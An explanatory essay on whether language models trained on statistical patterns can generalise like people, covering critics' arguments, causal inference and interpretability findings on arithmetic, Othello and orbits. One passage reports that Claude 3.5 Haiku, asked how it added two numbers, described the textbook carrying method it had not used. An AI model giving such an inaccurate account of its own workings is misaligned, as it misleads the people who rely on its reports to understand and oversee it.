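# Can statistical learning from data give language models human-style generalisation and self-correction?

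## What does the argument claim?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Developers make the models by fitting statistical patterns in enormous collections of text. For years, some linguists, cognitive scientists and economists have argued that this way of learning limits what the models can do. They say a system fitted to patterns cannot cope with situations unlike the ones it was fitted to, and cannot notice its own mistakes or learn from them as people can. They conclude that people should not trust such a system as they trust each other.

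The argument makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Some are plainly true of how the systems work. Others are predictions about behaviour, which experiments can check, and at least one is a view about what thinking is.

### How a language model is made

Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a comma. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a language model as a mathematical model of the distribution of tokens in public human writing. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for each token that might come next. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", most of the probability should fall on "Neil". Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, producing an answer one token at a time.

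The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, its weights, and training sets the weights. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. At each position the training software looks up how much probability the model gave to the token that really followed, and adds up the penalties:

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

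Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that got a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that got 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident misses add the most. The software repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, lowering the loss raises the probability that the model assigns to the training text as a whole. The formula scores the network's predictions but doesn't specify how the network arrives at them, and much of the dispute is about how it does so.

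A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it on curated examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check that an answer is right. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings change the same weights that pretraining set, rather than merely adding a filter to a finished model. After training ends, ordinary use does not change the weights.

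### Three meanings of "correlation"

Critics often sum this up by saying that a language model "only learns correlations". How serious that objection is depends on what "correlation" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It can miss relationships that aren't linear. If x ranges evenly from −1 to 1 and y is x squared, the coefficient is zero even though x completely determines y.

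In the study of language, "correlation" has a second, looser meaning: words turn up near each other. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, notes in slides from a talk (Bender, 2024) that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings, an idea she credits to Harris and Firth in the 1950s. Early language models worked on something close to this. They predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer, while modern models use much longer windows (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*).

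The third meaning is statistical dependence: knowing one thing changes the probability of another, whatever the reason. Consider how this sentence should end:

"Ana put the letter in the drawer and the key in the bowl, then opened the drawer and took out the …"

The next word is "letter". Swapping "letter" and "key" in the first half leaves the sentence with the same words overall and the same last five words, but changes the right continuation to "key". Counting which words appear together cannot distinguish the two versions, and neither can a five-word window. A correlation coefficient does not apply, because "letter" and "key" are not quantities. To predict the next word well, a model has to use a dependence that spans the whole sentence and reflects who put what where. Only the third meaning is broad enough to describe what these models fit.

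Statistical dependence is a very wide category that includes rules. In a text full of correct sums, for example, the digits after "37 + 45 =" depend statistically on the digits before them, and that dependence is addition. So the claim that models learn only statistical dependences excludes much less than it seems to, and anyone who concludes from it that models learn only superficial associations needs a further argument.

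### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the case against trusting language models runs like this:

1. Models learn only statistical dependences in their training data.
2. These dependences capture surface regularities, and not the rules or causes behind them.
3. So models fail on unfamiliar cases.
4. The statistics that produced an error also produce any check on it, so errors go unseen.
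5. Models do not learn from past mistakes.

Therefore their outputs do not merit the trust we give people.

The list is a composite, and its best-known defenders lean on different parts of it.

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors gave the argument its most famous phrase when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability). They described it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in the training data, without reference to meaning. Their claim adds a theory of meaning to premise 1. They argue that language pairs forms (letters, sounds) with meanings, and that the training data holds only the forms. In their view, readers find the output coherent because people cannot help looking for an intention behind fluent words. They also pointed to experiments in which researchers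 removed spurious cues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on them. A spurious cue is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in familiar cases but is not what makes it right.

The paper addressed the language models of its time, BERT and GPT-3. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a major part of training, so a current model's weights also reflect which of its own attempts succeeded. Bender's position has not softened, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines". In a lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, the fortune-telling toy. Taken literally, this is wrong, because language models get better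 at answering with training, unlike a toy that answers at random.

Shanahan makes the point better. A model continues "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", using the same process by which it names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon. The next-token loss does not separate what is true of the world from what is true in a novel, because it measures likelihood, not truth.

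Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College and longtime critic of bad uses of data, defends Premise 2 most bluntly. In Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, Smith treats language models as data mining applied to words. Data miners search for patterns without a theory, and as the number of variables grows, coincidental patterns multiply much faster than useful ones. For example, a trading strategy built on Google searches for the word "debt" returned 23.0% a year over the seven years its inventors studied, against 2.2% for buying and holding shares. Over the next seven years, it returned 2.81%, against 8.60%. Smith argues that more data and bigger models will not fix this problem, because the software lacks any understanding of how the words relate to the real world, and that hiring experts to correct the answers will not fix it either, because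 they cannot anticipate every question.

The debt strategy is a good warning about thin data, but it applies less well to language models than Smith suggests. The strategy relied on one numerical correlation, picked from many candidates on a short record. A coincidence like that does little to help a model predict new text, and developers routinely measure the loss on text they kept out of training. Coincidences mostly average out where data is plentiful, as with grammar or common facts. But the new text usually resembles the training text, so a good score on it doesn't prove that the model has found a cause or that it will perform well when conditions change. Whether data of this kind can ever reveal causes is a question for the theory of causal inference. Smith's list of real mishaps, from invented court cases to a dealership chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 car for $1, shows that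 failures happen but not how often.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the technology's most persistent critic, has defended premises 2, 3 and 4 together. He argues that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which a system can consult when it encounters a new case. *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, published shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, cites illegal chess moves by models whose training data contains the rules of chess many times over, a chart of Canadian prime ministers in which one died before he was born, and a list of British prime ministers with an R in their names that left out Winston Churchill. The last example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that receives text as tokens has no direct access to the letters inside a word. Marcus argues that any system with a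 proper model of these subjects could have checked its own answers, but that language models "do not sanity check their own work", and he ends the essay by advising readers to "never trust them".

A year later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) concedes that a new OpenAI model explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models while solving unfamiliar puzzle games. Marcus counts this as vindication, having campaigned for such world models for nearly a decade, but still calls the robustness of the ability "THE key question". If at least one system can build a world model, premise 2 no longer holds for every system, and the argument depends more on premise 3.

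Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has concentrated on premise 3. At a scientific meeting in early 2024, Mitchell said that understanding is, at its core, about being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a test that Mitchell built with Martha Lewis. Told that "abcd" becomes "abce" and asked what "ijkl" should become, both people and models answered "ijkm". The researchers then reordered the letters of the alphabet or replaced them with symbols, so that "the next letter" meant something new. People still did well, but every GPT model tested did worse.

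Those models date from early 2024 or earlier, so the result does not apply to current systems. Mitchell's definition remains more useful because it makes a philosophical-sounding word testable. A machine could meet it, and Mitchell does not deny that an AI system might one day do so. Mitchell has not declared the matter closed either. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese-language article on AI research, reports Mitchell's view that language models often make mistakes on spatial questions and physical scenarios, such as questions about a map the user has uploaded.

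The fullest recent statement of premise 4 is *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, by a group of philosophers and data scientists (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025). Their example is a user who asks why a car won't start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, then thickened oil, and concludes that the battery is more likely. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model produces this verdict because explanations in its training data tend to end with one, even though it looks like the result of weighing the two hypotheses. On their account, the verdict comes from the same learned associations as the hypotheses, so it isn't an independent check on them. They add that a model can assert a statement in one conversation and deny it in another without detecting the contradiction.

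They accept that outside tools can supply the missing check, and say that this proves their point. It does if their point is about the model alone. Shanahan makes the same distinction between the bare model, which has no access to anything it could check its words against, and the whole system around it, which may have such access.

Premise 5 is mainly an engineering fact that critics use as an objection. Using a model does not change its weights, so correcting it in one conversation does not change how the model itself behaves in the next. However, a product can store notes and feed them back into later conversations, and Lin warns against confusing these layers of memory. Lin also lists the lack of lasting learning among the real features of current systems that people mistake for limits on what such systems could become.

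### The trouble with "just"

Most people who reject the argument accept that language models match patterns and that developers train them to predict the next token, but they object to the word "just". Calling a model "just a pattern matcher" or "just autocomplete" suggests that it can only memorise, holds no general rules and must break down on anything new. None of these limits follows from the fact that a model matches patterns or predicts tokens, so each needs separate evidence.

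The argument fails at the step from how a system was trained to what it has become. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals survive and reproduce, and it produced a species that can do algebra. Likewise, next-token training favours whatever lowers the loss. Sometimes a memorised phrase is enough, but a network that must complete millions of different sums cannot store them all, and would do better to learn how to add. We cannot tell from the training objective which of the two a particular network has done.

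Lin similarly argues that a description of the token predictor alone can be a poor guide to what a whole system can do. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries, and the replies came back as text it could use.

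Shanahan anticipated part of this in 2022, conceding that training may discover internal mechanisms that deserve grander names than "sequence prediction". But in Shanahan's view, a bare model has no beliefs in the full sense, because it cannot compare its words with the world. That may be right about when to use the word "belief", but a system without beliefs could still be accurate on unfamiliar problems.

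Another worry is that the critics' position could become impossible to refute. When models beat people on a reasoning test, Floridi and colleagues reply that the training data may have contained many similar examples, much as a student may have seen enough worked solutions to handle the next one in the same format. If every success is attributed to pattern matching and every failure to a lack of understanding, no result could count against the argument. Floridi and colleagues also predict, however, that people will adapt to a small change in format, while the model may fail. This prediction restates premise 3, and tests could show it to be false.

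The objection to "just" removes a bad reason for believing premises 2 to 4, but it does not show that they are false. A model that could in principle have learned to add may still have memorised the answers.

### What "substitute" could mean

People who debate whether pattern learning can substitute for human thinking often misunderstand each other, because "substitute" can mean three things.

"Human-style" can mean that the model's answers on some set of tasks are as good as a competent person's. Floridi and colleagues grant this for many everyday explanations, where a model's hypothesis may be indistinguishable from a human one.

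Human-style generalisation can mean being as reliable as people in new conditions. A model must then perform as well as people under distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of cases it was trained on and those it now meets. Mitchell tested this with an altered alphabet, and Marcus sets the same requirement in his question about GPT-6 Astra. Matching people's results on familiar cases does not guarantee this reliability. In Mitchell's experiment, people and models gave the same answers on the ordinary alphabet but different answers on the altered one.

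"Human-style" can also mean that the process is the same. This is the main concern of Ray and Guest (2026) in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*. They ask how language models work and who is harmed, rather than whether the models work, and they criticise people who treat each improvement in capability as a reason to revise the critique. Bender responds similarly to people who say that humans are parrots too. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she says that people do reuse phrases they heard from others, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and because they want to communicate. Test scores could not settle this disagreement about process.

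Someone deciding whether to act on a model's answer mostly needs the second kind of substitute, while a teacher who wants students to learn to think has good reason to care about the third. Marcus warns against reading human minds into machines by remarking that rockets and cars both carry passengers but move them in different ways. Since both vehicles can get their passengers somewhere, the comparison also suggests that different mechanisms can serve the same purpose.

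How a system reaches its answers is still evidence of how reliable it is. People trust a colleague with an unfamiliar job partly because they know roughly how people think and where they tend to go wrong. A system that works differently may make mistakes that no person would, so good answers on one kind of problem are weaker evidence that it will do well on another.

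## Can training on correlations yield rules and knowledge of causes?

Premise 2 holds that models learn surface regularities from data, not the rules or causes that produce them. Rules and causes raise different problems. Enough correct sums give a learner all the information it needs to find the rule for addition, so the only question is whether it finds it. With causes, the data may not contain enough information, because two different causal arrangements can produce the same records. No learner can then tell from the records alone which arrangement is real.

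### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, created much of the modern mathematics of causation and sorts questions about the world into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, illustrates them with everyday examples:

- Seeing, written P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where x happened. What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
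- Doing, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if somebody steps in and makes x happen. If I take aspirin, will my headache go?
- Imagining, written P(y_x | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Pearl's claim is that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one.

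In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same illness, half are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
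| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The drug adds ten percentage points in each group, yet overall the treated patients recover less often than the untreated ones. The reason is that doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to do badly anyway. To find out what would happen if doctors treated everyone, we have to weight each group by its share of all patients:

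P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

So treating everyone would give 70% recovery and treating no one 60%. If X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the factor that influences both, the general formula is P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summing over the values z of Z. The ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | X), uses P(z | X) in place of P(z). For the treated patients, these weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give the misleading 58%.

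Recording severity isn't enough, because the calculation also relies on knowing that severity came before treatment. Suppose instead that doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and nurses recorded severity a week later, after the drug had made many patients worse. The table could be identical, but the bottom row would then be the right comparison, and treating everyone would give 58% recovery against 72% for treating no one. So the same records fit a drug that leads to ten more recoveries per hundred patients and one that leads to fourteen fewer. Knowing when the nurses assessed severity would help distinguish the two, as would a proper trial, but another million records in the same proportions wouldn't.

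Even a perfect trial leaves some third-level questions open. Among severe cases, a trial would find 50% recovery with the drug and 40% without. The drug might rescue 10% of these patients and harm nobody, or it might rescue 50% and kill the 40% who would have lived without it. Both possibilities fit the trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level of the hierarchy can't settle questions at higher levels, even with more data of the same kind or more computing. In the paper's drug example, a harmful drug looks helpful. People who take the drug survive 74% of the time and people who don't survive 32% of the time, but giving it to everyone would yield 25%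 survival, against 40% if nobody took it. The figures differ because doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and those patients do well on it.

Pearl concluded in 2018 that a machine learning system stays at the level of seeing so long as it optimises some property of observed data, and that "the nature of our objective function does not matter". A theorem supports this conclusion. Gary Smith makes the same point informally, without a theorem, when he complains in Mind Matters that data mining cannot separate useful causation from useless correlation.

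### Does the theorem apply to a system that reads?

The theorem is about data that comes from the system being studied, such as patient records for a question about patients. A language model trains mostly on what people have written about such systems. The sentence "In a randomised trial, the drug raised recovery from 60% to 70%" is a string of words for the model to predict, but it also reports the result of an intervention that researchers have already carried out, so it contains causal information that observation alone can't provide.

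In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with a co-author, Pearl said that the restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text can carry information about interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle in which two soldiers in a firing squad shoot on a signal and the prisoner dies. Asked what would have happened if one of them had held fire, ChatGPT explained, after some prompting, that the other soldier's bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need the same coaching again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

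Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) turned that suspicion into a formal conjecture in *Causal Parrots*. People can learn that temperature falls with altitude by taking measurements up a mountain or by reading it in Wikipedia, and a language model learns it the second way. Zečević and colleagues say the model picks up "correlations of causal facts", meaning that it learns which answers occur with which questions in text. On this view, a model gets a causal question right only when the training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to lower the training loss. It would repeat false causal claims just as readily, since text contains plenty of those.

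Zečević and colleagues asked models questions because they couldn't test the whole conjecture, which would have meant tracing which facts were in the training data and showing that repeating them was optimal. One set of questions described a chain ("A causes B, B causes C, …") and asked whether an early link causes a later one. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got them all right, though the researchers warn that the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. I find another of their tests more informative because it used made-up nouns such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg".

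GPT-3 got none of those six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. No text records what Quabs cause, so a model can't answer by reciting a fact about them and has to apply something closer to the general rule that causes chain together. The rule is very simple, but a model that applies it to new words is doing more than the conjecture allows.

A model could also learn from text how to find causes, which is more useful than a stock of causal facts. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether that is possible without any practice. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and different causal links each time. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximise a chosen variable. A neural network learned only by imitating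 recordings of the expert. D never influenced E in these recordings, even indirectly.

Lampinen and colleagues then let the network choose its own actions in worlds where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, detected the link, and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simple strategies, such as acting on whichever variable correlated best with the target. In a ten-variable version where only five mattered, it learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including combinations it had never encountered.

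A related test used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained purely to predict text. Chinchilla had to find out by experiment which property of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could solve cases where the answer was the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

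None of this contradicts the theorem, because the recordings were full of someone else's interventions and the network still had to intervene in the new world to learn how it worked. But the internet also contains many reports of interventions, from scientific papers to accounts of fixing broken software, and these are still reports of experiments even when a model only reads them. Lampinen and colleagues note that their worlds were small, had no feedback loops, and allowed only a few kinds of experiment.

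### How well do models infer causes?

Even if something is possible, ordinary language models may not do it well. The evidence on how well they do it has changed quickly, and it depends a lot on what a test requires.

In some tests, a model is given correlations and must work out which causal conclusions follow. Suppose A and B are unrelated, each is related to C, and A and B become related once we look only at cases with the same value of C. If there are no hidden common causes, no loops and no effects that exactly cancel out, then A and B must both cause C. So with assumptions like these, observation can sometimes establish the direction of a cause. The Corr2Cause benchmark consists of puzzles like this. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, compared models on it using F1, a score out of 100 that rewards both finding valid conclusions and avoiding invalid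 ones. Random guessing scored 20 and GPT-4 scored 29. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long working before it answers), scored 66, and 84 when they split the procedure into four separate prompts.

A good score on the same benchmark can mislead. An older model fine-tuned on these puzzles scored 95, then fell to 55 when researchers reworded them. *CausalFlip* (2026) raises a similar worry about causal tests in general, that models can often score well by noticing which words tend to go together. One remedy is to strip the words of meaning. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal systems as runnable programs, with nonsense strings for variable names. Running a program gives the correct answer to any what-if question about the system, so the programs can supply as much training material as needed. Training on these systems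 improved models' causal reasoning on unseen medical material and on benchmarks built by others. Because the variable names were nonsense, learning which familiar words go together would explain little of this improvement.

Those questions describe the mechanisms involved. Models do worse when they have to supply the mechanisms themselves. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, was far from perfect on open-ended what-if questions, and that models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable.

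In the hardest of these tests, models have to find the causes by experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the model could run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. *ACED* assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses was no help. A case counted as solved only if the repair recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement and the model explained the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. In a companion test, where the question named the causal relationship to check, nine of 17 models scored 96% or more in at least one set-up.

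A trace of every experiment shows that the two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the right direction in almost 90% of cases. But they tried a repair that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they usually missed the right dose or a second control. No model repaired more than 6% of cases with two independent faults. Record-keeping was part of the problem. Models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, and showing GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its score from 41% to 56%.

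These look more like failures of search and bookkeeping than a failure to distinguish observing from intervening, although Chen and colleagues caution that further experiments are needed to establish the reason. A short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them, did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, finding working repairs in 51% of cases compared with 53%. Correlation is therefore a good way to choose what to test, as long as the tests are then run.

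People are in much the same position. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we never perceive one event forcing another to happen. We repeatedly see flame and heat together, and habit leads us to expect the heat. Bareinboim and colleagues quote his line that nature "has kept us at a great distance from all her secrets". People can act on things to see what happens, and Pearl thinks we are also born with a template for causal models. Both would help us gather and organise evidence, but that evidence is still a record of what followed what. If learning from regularities ruled out knowledge of causes, people wouldn't have any either.

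### A network that learned to add

Examining a network's internal computations can sometimes show whether it has found a rule. The clearest case is a small one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

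They then worked out from the weights what the trained network was doing. It had turned addition into rotation:

1. It represents each input number a as a point on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting from 0 to 113 takes the point round the circle exactly k times. The network used five values of k.

2. It combines the two inputs by multiplying these quantities, following a school trigonometry identity: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A matching identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The result is the point reached by rotating through a and then through b.

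3. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The last score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the difference is 113, which is a whole number of turns. Because circles repeat, the wrap-around needs no separate step. With only one value of k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, nearly as high as the right one. Adding the scores from five circles widens the gap, because a wrong answer that nearly lines up on one circle is well off on others.

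Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five frequencies ruined its answers, while removing everything else did no harm. Nobody had programmed the trigonometry into the network. It learned the method by lowering a prediction loss on examples, and the method worked on the 70% of sums it had never seen.

Early in training, the network answered its training sums perfectly but failed on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Thousands of steps later, its performance on unseen sums rose steeply. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier named this delayed jump "grokking". Measurements of the network's internals show a more gradual change than the sudden jump suggests. The network memorised for about the first 1,400 steps. Over roughly the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric method while its test results improved little. It then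 shed the memorised answers, and the jump came during this last stage.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, drove the change. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than using one method that covers them all, so the network gradually switched to the single method. However, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to the design led networks to learn a different procedure for the same sums.

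### Boards, robots and maps

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) used a more complex task than modular addition, the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The researchers trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves in about 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its predictions were illegal about 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed from training every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, and then tested the network on those games, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't memorised games.

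To see how it managed, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also edited the activity to change the colour of a disc. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that can't arise in a real game. This is strong evidence that the network was using an internal representation of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that this representation was easier to read than first thought, because the network encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

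Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes similar evidence from Charles Jin at MIT, who trained a language model on programs that steer a simple simulated robot. Midway through training, the model's programs were grammatical but didn't do what they should. About three-quarters of the way through, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's activity. To check whether the probe had learned the task by itself, Jin changed what the commands meant. The probe did not follow the change, which suggests that the model itself was tracking the robot.

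The same article describes a less successful model, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi journeys. It planned usable routes, but when they reconstructed the street map implied by the model, they found flyovers and direct connections that don't exist in Manhattan. These errors hardly mattered on ordinary trips. When the researchers added closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes.

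### Patchworks that pass for rules

In Othello, too, the network may rely on a collection of separate rules to work out its internal board. A group writing on the forum LessWrong in 2024 argued that it uses many local rules, each tied to particular squares and moves, rather than one general procedure for flipping discs.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found much the same in ordinary arithmetic. They studied several language models, including versions of Llama 3, on short sums such as 226 − 68. A small fraction of the neurons accounted for most of the models' performance, and most of these responded to a simple pattern. Some became active when the result lay in a certain range, say between 150 and 180. Others responded to an even input or to a result with a particular last digit. Each neuron slightly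 raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them favour 158, so it ends up the most probable. Switching off the neurons relevant to a particular sum made the model much more likely to get it wrong. In a model whose training history was available, these heuristics were the main source of correct answers from early on, and no general method later replaced them, whereas one did in the modular-addition network.

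A bag of heuristics can handle sums that were not in the training data, so it is not memorisation. But it works only when enough of its patterns overlap on the right answer. When too few do, it has no other way to work out the sum, unlike a child who has learned the rule.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a striking negative result from physics. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting stars, and it learned to predict a planet's next positions from its past ones almost perfectly. The simulations used Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had organised its knowledge around that law, it should have adapted easily to a closely related task. So the researchers trained it a little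 further to output the force acting on each planet, then used software to search for the formula that best described its outputs. The resulting formulas bore no resemblance to Newton's, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The same method, applied to Othello, showed that models tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. That makes sense given the training, because predicting a legal move requires knowing which moves are legal, and further detail about the board doesn't help predict that move.

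The orbit experiment shows that the network did not find the inverse-square law under that training, but it doesn't show that the network couldn't represent the law. Strange Loop Canon's *Epicycles All The Way Down* passes on this fair caveat, although the essay sides with the sceptics. Its title refers to the astronomers who predicted the planets' positions for centuries by adding circles upon circles. They had good data and didn't find the law either. So the result counts against the idea that accurate prediction brings understanding, but it doesn't show a difference between machines and people.

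### What large models do

Language models contain both kinds of machinery, sometimes for a single sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the answer at around 92. Another finds the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit component is a reusable piece of arithmetic, since it also became active where the text contained no obvious sum, such as when the model worked out the year of a journal volume from the volume number. Yet when asked how it got the answer, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one, so a model's explanation of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

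Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, a line that coils as it rises, and add by something close to the rotations in the modular-addition network. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia. The findings may well be compatible, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is also responding to one position on a circle with ten steps. Whether to call the mechanism a rule or a patchwork then depends partly on how closely one looks at the individual neurons, and it is more useful to ask which sums the model gets right.

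Large models also combine facts through intermediate steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas representation with California's, the answer changed to Sacramento, which would not happen if the model had merely stored "Dallas" and "Austin" together. But models can chain only a limited number of steps. Communications of the ACM reports work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" Models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but sometimes in too late a layer for the second step to work.

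### When a rule beats a patchwork

Premise 2 is false as a general claim, because at least some networks trained only to predict have found rules that we can write down and check. It is still true in many particular cases. A few conditions seem to determine when it holds, though researchers have tested these mostly in small networks.

For a network to learn a rule, memorising has to be penalised or inadequate. The modular-addition network had a penalty on its weights and trained long enough for the penalty to take effect. In that study, networks without the penalty kept their memorised answers, while networks trained on much more of the addition table learned the method without the long delay.

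The training data has to be varied enough to include cases where approximate rules fail. When Li and colleagues trained their Othello network on roughly 140,000 human championship games instead of 20 million random ones, it proposed illegal moves about 5% of the time. The championship dataset was much smaller, and good players also avoid most of the strange positions where a partly correct rule would give the wrong answer.

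Learning the rule also has to improve the network's predictions. In Othello it does, because a network that doesn't track the positions of the discs will keep proposing illegal moves. Orbits are smooth, so a network can extend them very accurately without representing the force that bends them. Strange Loop Canon argues more generally that for any pattern, there are more programs that could have produced it than there are patterns, so something besides fit to the data has to favour the true program.

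To apply a rule that takes many steps, a model must either fit the steps into its network's layers or store its intermediate results somewhere. It can store them in its chain of thought, the working it writes before its final answer. This is probably part of why reasoning models did so much better on Corr2Cause.

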